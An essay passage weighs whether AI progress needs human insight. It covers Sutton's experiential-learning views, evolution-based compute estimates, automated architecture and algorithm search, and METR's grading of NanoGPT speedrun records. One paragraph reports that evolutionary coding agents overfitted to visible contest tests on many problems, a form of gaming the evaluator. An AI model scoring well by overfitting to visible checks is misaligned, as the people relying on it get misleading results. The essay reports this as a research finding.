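Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but in practice people get locked into relying on human knowledge and others overtake them. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology. The history of Go programs is a partial counterexample, since DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and then itself stopped using them within two years. Patel concluded in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that imitation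 learning and reinforcement learning complement each other.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about whether a language model has a basis for learning from experience. Sutton argued that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth that the system can later check. He said a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say, and its weights don't change when a person's reply is unexpected. Patel answered that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't, because predicting tokens doesn't change the world.

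Sutton's objection applies well to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. It applies less well to later training that rewards the model for solving mathematics problems correctly. Sutton conceded that a system can have a goal in this later training, but he treated mathematics as a special case because its rules are known.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton describe the alternative in more detail. They divide recent AI history into an era of simulation, when systems like AlphaZero mastered games, and an era of human data, when AI gained breadth through language models but lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect agents in the coming era to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act on the world through more than text, and plan by predicting the effects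 of their actions.

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, agents' rewards would come from measured results. At present, an expert often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, and they argue that an agent trained this way can't find strategies its judges fail to appreciate. A health assistant could instead learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. In their thought experiment, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Moving from one to the next took experiments, which imitation could not replace.

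That is a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but it doesn't show that imitation is a bad way to start, since the people who moved beyond Newton's mechanics had learned it first.

### The new ideas he still wants

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that existing technology was a strong enough foundation for all this, given "appropriately chosen algorithms". Sutton has since put much more weight on the algorithms. galtay's notes on his talk at a 2025 conference record him naming inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck. The man who wrote the bitter lesson thinks the field is short of ideas more than of chips, and he is specific about which ideas it needs:

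- **Learning without forgetting.** Training a network on something new can destroy what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy is OaK's separate, learned step size for every weight. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change.
- **Generate and test.** Ordinary training sets a network's weights at random once, at the start, and gradually uses up that variety, after which the network may struggle to learn anything new. An algorithm called continual backprop keeps adding units with fresh random weights, and normal training then tests whether they are useful.
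- **Problems the agent sets itself.** In the five steps of Sutton's OaK design, listed in Amii's summary, the agent constructs a feature, sets itself a subtask based on it, learns an "option" (a way of behaving that solves the subtask), learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with that model. Sutton's illustration at MIT was a video of a baby working through a set of toys and trying to get a sound to happen again.
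- **Planning with learned models.** Sutton told Sequoia that no system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it. This is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero did so in games. Javed's narrower version is that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered for itself.

By the definition used here, each of these would be a conceptual discovery if it worked, because each changes what a system learns or how it learns. But they are unfinished. The Tech reports that Sutton said the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still didn't have it, which was the main reason he had no large-scale example of OaK to show. Javed says developers would have to train a language model from scratch to use the new algorithms, and he expects results to get worse before they get better.

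Sutton imagines that the core of an intelligent agent might fit on five pages of code. He may be right, but a short program can be hard to find. The formula for self-attention, for example, fits on one line, and the field took decades to find it.

### Trask's bill for starting again

Andrew Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, his reply to the interview, that learning everything from experience would take far too much computation, because it would mean re-running evolution instead of starting from its results. He estimates that evolution may have used more than 10⁵⁰ operations, counting neural activity in every organism that contributed to our development, while current AI models use about 10²⁶. He regards text as a compressed record of the results of evolution's computation.

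He bases the larger number on 4.5 billion years and roughly 10³⁰ organisms, without showing the steps between. If 10³⁰ organisms were alive at any one time, each would need to perform about 700 operations a second to reach the total:

10⁵⁰ / (10³⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) ≈ 700

But a population that large consists almost entirely of microbes, which have no neurons. If 10³⁰ is instead the number of creatures that ever lived, each needs to perform 10²⁰ operations in its lifetime. A human brain, commonly estimated to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 28 hours to perform that many, while a tiny worm performing 10⁴ a second would take 300 million years.

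The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a more careful estimate to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* that her estimate counts only animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at a time and that the average one was no more capable than a worm. That gives 10²⁵ operations a second, or a total of 10⁴¹ over about 10¹⁶ seconds, which is a billionth of Trask's figure.

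Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes another of Cotra's comparisons, the computation one human brain performs while it matures. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶.

| What the estimate counts | Operations | Compared with the largest known training run |
|---|---|---|
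| One human brain growing up | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | the same |
| All animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times more |
| Trask's figure for evolution | 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10²³ times more |

Even the 10⁴¹ figure is far out of reach. If computation doubled every two years, reaching it would take about 95 years, and reaching Trask's figure would take 155. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 95 years would shrink to about 20, but much of the growth came from higher spending, which can't keep rising that fast for two decades.

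The estimate could also be too low, because simulating evolution requires simulating a world. A commenter in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* replies that fairly simple games might be enough. Pope gives a reason the estimate could be too high in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. What a generation of animals learns is lost when it dies, so much of the neural activity in these totals went into relearning the same things. Sutton's agents would avoid that waste. He told Patel that people could train one agent and copy it as the starting point for the next, a "huge savings" that he thinks matters much more than learning from people.

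Trask also misdescribes Sutton's proposal, which is for people to design a learner and have it learn from experience, not to evolve one from nothing. If the design were as good as a newborn's brain, the computation needed might be closer to 10²⁴ than to 10⁴¹. But children also have parents, schools and books, and they are born with more than a general ability to learn. Trask's main point therefore holds despite his arithmetic. Inherited knowledge saves an enormous amount of computation, unless someone finds a learning method good enough to replace it.

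Silver is now testing that possibility at a new laboratory. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, who are investors in the laboratory, says it aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation.

### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check has already reduced the need for human examples in some fields. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

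That small share may still have mattered a lot. A system learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, random choices would find it about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A model that has learned enough from people to choose correctly 90% of the time would find it about once in 194 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), and could improve from there. AlphaZero didn't need this help, because a beginner playing against itself still wins some games.

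Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its model developed problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives instead of explicit teaching. This training did without people's worked solutions, but it built on what the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

People also have to supply the tasks and the checkers. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile of a data company, describes how the industry moved from labelling data to building environments where agents can practise, and concludes that human work changed at each stage but never disappeared. Rogers cites the researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

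Synthetic data, which a model or program generates for training, raises a similar question. Sutton calls it "a big mistake", because any program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one. Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. When Huang suggested using the loss curve to decide, Javed asked who would generate the data if all the laboratories' engineers went on holiday. That was a fair question given how laboratories worked in 2026, but the objection becomes weaker as AI systems take over more of the engineers' work.

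Rogers argues in her slides that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer, but that the facts have to keep coming from people. This is right about customs, current events and how people use words, but too broad for mathematics and programming, where a checker can confirm a result that nobody had written down. The checker adds information the model lacked by showing which of its attempts were correct.

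By late 2026, language models' dependence on human data had fallen most on tasks where a machine could check the answer, though some of that dependence had shifted to the choice of tasks. It was still strong elsewhere. Even the experiential agents that Silver and Sutton describe would often learn from people, for example by asking whether a cake tasted good. Silver and Sutton count the answer as experience because the person reports a result instead of predicting one, but the agent still depends on a person to provide it.

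### Research agents that have read the literature

A research agent built on a language model starts with the results of past human insight. Its training text includes papers on residual connections, attention and the Chinchilla rule, along with code and years of discussion about what failed. AlphaZero started without human games, so its victories showed that centuries of chess knowledge were unnecessary for winning. A research agent's success can't show that human knowledge of AI is unnecessary, because the agent still has that knowledge from its training.

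Researchers could remove some of the human knowledge from the training text by using only text written before a discovery, then giving the model the problem that the discovery solved. For instance, a model trained on nothing later than 2016 could try to improve on recurrent networks. The developers would have to carefully exclude later material, and the model would still draw on human work published up to that year. But if it arrived at something like the transformer, that would be real evidence that a machine could have supplied this insight.

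Human researchers also depend on their predecessors. Trask notes that physicists inherit calculus instead of deriving it again, and nobody concludes that they have no ideas of their own. An agent that relies on earlier work might likewise make the next discovery. It can also go beyond its training text by running experiments and learning from the results, as Silver and Sutton recommend. Its success could show that further progress no longer needs new human insight, but not that progress never needed it.

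## Automated search for architectures and learning rules: who sets the search space

Research agents built on language models are the latest of several attempts to apply the bitter lesson to AI design. Since 2016, researchers have written programs that search for better network architectures or learning rules without a person proposing each one. The results include some real discoveries, but people had to set up every search.

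### The parts of a search

In all these systems, a search method proposes a candidate from the search space, an evaluator scores it, and the score usually affects what the method proposes next. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats the space, the search method and the evaluation method as separate components, which makes it possible to ask how much each contributes. The compute budget links them, because the number of candidates a search can try is its total computation divided by the computation needed to score one.

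For each search, what matters is whether the space contained something better than its designers already knew, and whether the search found it.

### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, to design image networks. For each convolutional layer, the controller chose the filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers to connect to. The system then trained the resulting network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on images kept out of training. Reinforcement learning adjusted the controller to make accurate designs more likely.

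The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says the search used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours. The search's best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for the best human design.

People defined the options for the search and also made some design choices themselves. For the best network, they decided that layers 13 and 24 should shrink the image. After the search finished, they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%. Without the added filters, the network would have had a higher error than the similar one designed by people.

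With 64 combinations of filter size and filter count per layer, a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs, even before counting the connections, and all of them are convolutional. Zoph and Le's search for language networks had a similar limit. The controller assembled the repeating unit of a recurrent network from additions, multiplications and four simple functions, plus a memory variable borrowed from the LSTM. It tried 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible units. The best one reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 66.0 to 62.4 on a standard test, and its first few steps resembled an LSTM's. A year later, Vaswani and colleagues did better by removing recurrence, which this search could not have done because every candidate was a unit of a recurrent network.

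Later work suggested that the choice of search space accounted for much of the success. Li and Talwalkar picked designs at random from the search spaces of DARTS, a leading method, and stopped unpromising training runs early. Their best image network had an error rate of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, another leading method. On language, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS still beat this baseline. But when Li and Talwalkar let all the random candidates share one set of trained weights, which greatly reduces the computation needed to score each one, random search roughly matched DARTS on images and set a new record for architecture search methods on language.

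This doesn't prove that guided search is useless, since Zoph and Le's controller found clearly better designs than random search in their own 2016 comparison. But Li and Talwalkar argue that published comparisons generally made random search look worse than it was. They also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018 and found none that others could reproduce exactly.

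### AutoML-Zero

Random search does well when good designs are common, and experts had made them common by building these spaces out of layers that already worked. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that help. They searched over whole learning algorithms written with 65 basic operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. They deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each algorithm had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to change the memory after receiving the right answer.

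The search method imitated evolution:

1. Start with a population of empty programs.
2. Pick a few programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Change the copy at random, for instance by inserting an instruction or altering a constant.
4. Score the copy on a set of small tasks and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest program and repeat from step 2.

Good programs were rare in this space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about 1 random program in 10⁷ did as well as a hand-written one, and for slightly harder tasks only about 1 in 10¹² did. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

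The search was feasible only because each test was tiny. Real and colleagues reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, so that one processor core could score 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, 10,000 cores running for five days could score at least 8 trillion programs.

In the best-known result, an evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network contributed to an error. Real and colleagues helped the search a lot by generating the data with a two-layer network, allowing only the operations that such a network needs, and fixing the length of each part of the program to match the known solution.

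A broader experiment removed these restrictions and used real photographs. The best evolved program was 84.06% accurate at telling two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The evolved program used several techniques that researchers already knew but had not put into the search space, including adding noise to its input, scaling its gradients to a fixed length and combining weights from different stages of training.

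The space also excluded some of the field's most useful ideas, including convolution and batch normalisation, which needs to process several examples together. People had to analyse the evolved code by hand before it would work properly on new tasks, because some of its constants suited only the tasks on which it had evolved.

### A reinforcement learning rule

A reinforcement learning rule specifies how an agent should change after it acts and receives a reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a system learn such a rule from toy problems. The system found its own alternative to the value function, the usual prediction of future reward. DeepMind published a much larger version in *Nature* in 2025, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) also describe on a web page, *disco rl*.

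1. Each agent chooses actions and also makes extra predictions, whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. A separate meta-network uses the agent's predictions and rewards to define the loss that the agent should reduce. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it.
3. Many agents learn from the same meta-network, each in its own environment.
4. The system measures how well they perform and calculates how to adjust the meta-network so that they would have learned better.

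Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked in environments that weren't used to discover it, and for much larger agents than those that were. It beat or rivalled the best hand-designed rules on several benchmarks. Adding more varied environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up project, reports that discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34 billion in all.

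People decided that agents would learn by gradient descent on a loss, designed the meta-network, and chose the environments and the measure of success, but they left open what the agents should predict. Oh and colleagues found that some of the learned predictions anticipated large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices would be, and they consider what these predictions represent to be new. By the definition used here, this is a conceptual discovery because the system arrived at a new choice of what to learn, and it is the clearest one among these searches. Its form limits its use to other researchers, because the rule is a neural network and they cannot simply read the idea off as an equation.

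The choice of environments may matter more than it seems. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that the rule's successes were on single-agent benchmarks. Learning in a team is a different problem, because each agent's learning changes the situation its partners are learning from.

### AlphaEvolve

AutoML-Zero changed programs at random. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?". The user supplies a scoring function and a complete starting program, with markers around the parts that may change. Two Gemini models then propose edits to earlier programs, and the system runs and scores each new version. Because the models' edits draw on extensive programming knowledge, thousands of proposals can be enough,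 whereas AutoML-Zero needed trillions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Mathematicians had long known how to restate the problem as splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, so the search had an exact number to reduce, the number of pieces. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program for finding such splits and improved it through 15 successive changes. For some other matrix sizes, it did better after researchers added their own ideas to the starting program.

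Novikov and colleagues also tested the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. So it found new results, but on problems that people had stated precisely. It made a more modest kind of contribution to AI itself by speeding up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Part of the speedup came from a faster way to carry out their matrix multiplications, which doesn't change what the models learn.

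Stating a problem precisely can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests how much the elaborate search procedure contributes. The researchers gave two simple methods $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. The second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve stayed far ahead, with 593 against 438, on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in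 11 dimensions. It probably had a bigger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared searching harder with stating the problem better. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and each of the simpler methods also reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, every method they ran reached 0.3482. By these rounded figures, the new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

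A search can also reach a high score without discovering much. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The systems' most common type of edit was to adjust numerical settings. They changed a program's structure less often, although such changes were among the most likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines they added exactly matched lines they had deleted earlier. On programming contests, where the researchers could rescore solutions on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems.

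### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, introduced in July 2025, applies the same approach to the architecture of language models. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as moving beyond search spaces defined by people, because its language models can write any code. But the researchers still set limits. They told it to improve linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and chose an existing design, DeltaNet, as the starting point. They also gave it notes on about 100 papers on linear attention.

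The system tested 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet over 14 tests, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design.

Much of that gain came on tests that had guided the search. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests used during development, but by only 0.25 points on six new ones. The five finalists also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up project, acknowledges that such designs may not match the speed of the best human-engineered ones.

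Xu and colleagues note that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly as the system ran more experiments. This shows that more computation produced more designs above a fixed standard, but not that the designs kept improving at that rate or that the 105 designs represent separate ideas.

The researchers used a language model to classify where the components of the 105 designs came from. It attributed 48.6% to the human papers, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original ideas. Among all 1,773 designs, the original share was 10.1%. The classification depends on a model's judgement, but it is consistent with the designs, which mostly combine familiar parts such as gates and convolutions in new ways.

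ASI-Arch's evaluator automatically discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means that the network has access to the tokens it should predict. This precaution is sensible, but it would also have discarded a breakthrough that lowered the loss by that much.

A successor, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026), fixes some of these weaknesses. The researchers gave 16 agents backgrounds in different sciences and had them share results over 80 rounds. Each candidate got the same amount of computation, so a design that needed more computation per word had to train on less text. The best design adds a second, simpler memory to an existing network, and it also beat that network at 1.3 billion weights. But the agents could change only the part of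 the network that stores and retrieves information. The researchers fixed the network's depth, width and other layers.

### How many candidates a budget buys

Each trial takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a laboratory could use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a search, about as much as the largest known training run used.

| Size of each trial | FLOP per trial | Trials the budget buys |
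|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights, 1 billion tokens (ASI-Arch's first stage) | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 billion |
| 150 million weights, 15 billion tokens (Liu and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 37 million |
| 1.3 billion weights, 15 billion tokens (ASI-Arch's last stage) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 million |
| The largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

If the laboratory used no more compute on the search than on its largest run, comparing 1,773 designs, as ASI-Arch did, would require each trial to be at least 1,773 times smaller than that run. If it used only a tenth as much, each trial would have to be 17,730 times smaller. The search would also take time, because each round depends on the results of the previous one. Ten rounds of two-month training runs would take 20 months.

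The evaluator therefore has to be a small, low-compute test that stands in for the performance people want, even though a design's advantage may change with scale, as the transformer's did.

Testing designs in stages saves computation. By the same formula, ASI-Arch used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on its 1,773 small trials and about 6 × 10²⁰ on its five largest, so most of the computation went to testing the few designs that had passed the earlier stages. A design that did badly at 20 million weights never reached the largest trials, even if it might have done well at a billion.

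Laboratories can also fit curves to trials of several sizes. *ArchSpace* (2026) did this for two current architectures and predicted their losses at up to ten times the largest compute budget tested, with an average error of 0.32%. At a loss of 3, an error of that size is equivalent to misjudging the computation by about 10% on Gundlach and colleagues' curve for a modern transformer. That is accurate enough to recognise a method that halves the computation needed, but not one that saves 5%. However, the largest known run uses about four billion times as much computation as one of ASI-Arch's small trials, so predicting from one to the other would mean extrapolating much further than tenfold.

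The amount of compute each trial takes also determines how much prior knowledge a search needs. AutoML-Zero could find good programs as rare as 1 in 10¹² because it scored thousands of programs a second. If good architectures were equally rare, a random search using ASI-Arch's small trials would need about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to find one, or 240 times the compute of the largest known training run. In ASI-Arch, about three-quarters of the candidates beat the baseline, largely because the language models already contained knowledge of the field and had notes on its papers. Human knowledge, which Zoph and Le put into a menu of filter sizes, now enters the search mainly through text.

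### Does the regress matter?

People chose the search spaces, search methods and evaluators in all these projects. If a program made those choices instead, people would still have to make similar choices for that program. The same regress arises for Sutton's meta-methods.

A defender of the bitter lesson can grant this and argue that each level needs less insight than the one below. A person who devises one search method may never have to think about the thousands of designs it finds. The argument is most plausible where almost any reasonable search method works.

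The evidence supports the claim that search methods need little human insight. Random search nearly matched specialised methods in the DARTS spaces, and simple sampling nearly matched elaborate systems on most of the mathematical problems. The search method matters more when the space contains less human knowledge. In AutoML-Zero, random search failed on all but the simplest tasks, but a basic form of evolution was enough.

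The argument that AI progress needs little human insight is much weaker for the search space and the evaluator. A better formulation of the uncertainty inequality achieved far more than any search using the old one. When Liu and colleagues scored designs only on how well they predicted text, the search found improvements that carried over less reliably to other tests. The agents' organisation also mattered, since the search stalled early when the agents did not have different scientific backgrounds. Researchers are still working out how to choose between methods for discovering reinforcement learning rules, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

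AI systems have begun to make some of these higher choices. When Xu and colleagues let an AI system select and summarise the papers for ASI-Arch, the best score in a short search was 2.55, compared with 2.52 using notes that people had prepared. Two runs with the human notes differed by more than that, so the result is best read as a tie. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) found that frontier language models were much better than human experts at predicting which of two training set-ups would win in small artificial experiments. The models were weaker at comparing architectures than optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights, and they often gave the same answer when a change of data should have reversed it.

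The discovered reinforcement learning rule supports the defender in a different way. Its designers improved it by adding environments and experience, without needing a new search method. If that continued to work, people could make progress at the higher level mainly by using more computation, as the bitter lesson would predict.

A direct test of the regress argument would change one level at a time. Researchers could replace an expert's choice of search space with a beginner's or a machine's, then do the same for the evaluator and for the method that chooses both, and measure how much worse the final result gets. If the defender is right, the loss should shrink at each higher level. Each comparison would have to use the same total computation, including failed attempts, and a final test that the system had never seen. The result would be more convincing if the same set-up worked in many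 fields without experts spending months adjusting it for each.

Researchers could run a small version of this test on the uncertainty inequality. They could give an agent the old formulation and only the literature published before Gideoni and colleagues' paper, then see whether it rewrites the problem by itself and gets down to 0.3482.

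## The NanoGPT speedrun: deep and shallow ideas in 77 records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each record builds on the code of the previous one, and entrants usually say where their idea came from. Clark described how researchers spend their time to argue that AI research is mostly assembly. The speedrun offers a way to measure how much each kind of change contributed to faster training.

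### How the contest works

In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) asks entrants to train a network on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. At that loss, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it had to pick the next token from 27 equally likely ones (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Entrants can change the network, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of training text. They must also repeat their run often enough to show that the result wasn't luck.

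The speedrun's target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. His run took 45 minutes and used 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, the record run took 3 minutes and used 0.73 billion. Training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens nearly 14-fold, so almost all of the net gain came from learning more from each token rather than processing tokens faster.

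As in chess, the evaluator is exact, which probably makes the contest easier to automate than most work on AI.

### METR's grades

In April 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a classification of 77 speedrun records. The records' 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a speed-up of about 31×. One METR author, with help from Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, graded how non-obvious each idea was.

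| Grade | Meaning | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or changing a setting | Upgrading to PyTorch 2.5.0 | 13.1 to 12.0 minutes |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size (the text used per training step) in three phases | 134.9 to 132.2 seconds |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious one from another area | Paired head attention, a new form of attention | 3.1% faster |
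| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | The Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes |

METR reports that shallow and moderate changes together "drove roughly 21x of the 31x". Because speed-ups multiply, this does not mean that those changes made up two-thirds of the progress. METR's other breakdown, by where ideas came from, shows the multiplication. It gives 6.7× for imported ideas, which entrants took directly from a paper or library, 3.0× for adapted ones and 1.6× for those invented in the contest. Their product is about 32, close to the total, while their sum is only 11.3.

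If the grades for depth work the same way, deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied the remaining factor of 31/21, or about 1.5. The share due to shallow and moderate changes is then

ln 21 / ln 31 ≈ 3.04 / 3.43 ≈ 0.89

or 89%, which leaves 11% for everything deeper. The same calculation gives imported ideas about 55% of the progress, adapted ones 32% and invented ones 14%.

The grades measure what the entrant added, not how much thought the idea had originally taken, so they support Clark less strongly than they seem to. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a bigger gain than Muon's, by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for writing efficient forms of attention. METR calls the library sophisticated but the contribution essentially a migration. Grading this record as deep would raise the share of deeper ideas from 11% to 22%.

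Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research in this way. The first 20 records cut the time to just under 3 minutes, which is 79% of the total gain on the logarithmic scale. METR classed only one of them, Muon, as invented, compared with a third of the later records.

The shares also depend on when the count stops. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in October 2026, after METR's count ended. The method retrieves information about short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, and gives it to the model as hints. This sped up training 6-fold, more than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. If a grader called everything else since March shallow or moderate, the share of deeper ideas would rise to about 36% if this change were graded deep and fall to about 6% if it were graded shallow.

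The breakdown shows that many small changes can add up to a lot. Most of the records Brunborg lists from 2025 saved less than 3% each. But the breakdown doesn't settle whether progress is mostly assembly, because a single record can change it so much.

### Muon, the one breakthrough

AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon works on whole matrices of weights:

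1. It keeps a decaying sum of recent gradients, M ← μM + G. G is the latest gradient for one weight matrix, and μ, usually 0.95, sets how slowly older gradients fade.
2. Any matrix M is equal to a product U S Vᵀ. U and V contain a set of directions, and S contains a strength for each one, known as its singular value.
3. Muon replaces all the strengths with numbers close to 1, which gives O ≈ U Vᵀ.
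4. It updates the weights, W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

Calculating U, S and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead shrinks M until no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats this formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each pass keeps the directions and changes a strength *s* into as + bs³ + cs⁵. After five passes, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.77 and a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.70. A direction that was 50 times weaker than another is now almost as strong.

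Muon's designers had noticed that a few directions dominate ordinary updates to a transformer's matrices. They suspect that the weak directions also matter for learning and that Muon helps by strengthening them, but they describe this as speculation. The evidence that Muon works is firmer. Jordan estimates that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text as one trained with AdamW, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Muon was also still in use 12 records later, although anyone who could train faster by switching back to AdamW would have set a record.

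Muon was a conceptual discovery with many predecessors. Other researchers had evened out the strengths of updates as early as 2015, but with slower methods and without momentum (the decaying sum in step 1). A 2022 version added momentum after evening out the strengths, rather than before as Muon does, and lost to a well-tuned standard optimiser. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested the type of formula in step 3 for a related optimiser, Shampoo, and sent Jordan a draft of their paper. Jordan's group then found many of the details by experiment in an earlier contest on small images. Muon came from both theory and trial and error, and a research agent that had read the same papers might have combined the pieces too.

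Muon accounts for only about 7% of the contest's progress up to March 2026, or 14% counting two later records that improved it or spread its work over the eight chips. It has mattered far more elsewhere. According to *Muon*, a set of research notes, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested it on a 16-billion-weight model with 5.7 trillion tokens and needed about half as much computation as with AdamW. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a 2026 technical post, says Muon is becoming the preferred optimiser for leading language models and names Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5. The post adds that the time each Muon step takes grows rapidly with model size, and it introduces a faster version of the formula to address this. PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard optimiser.

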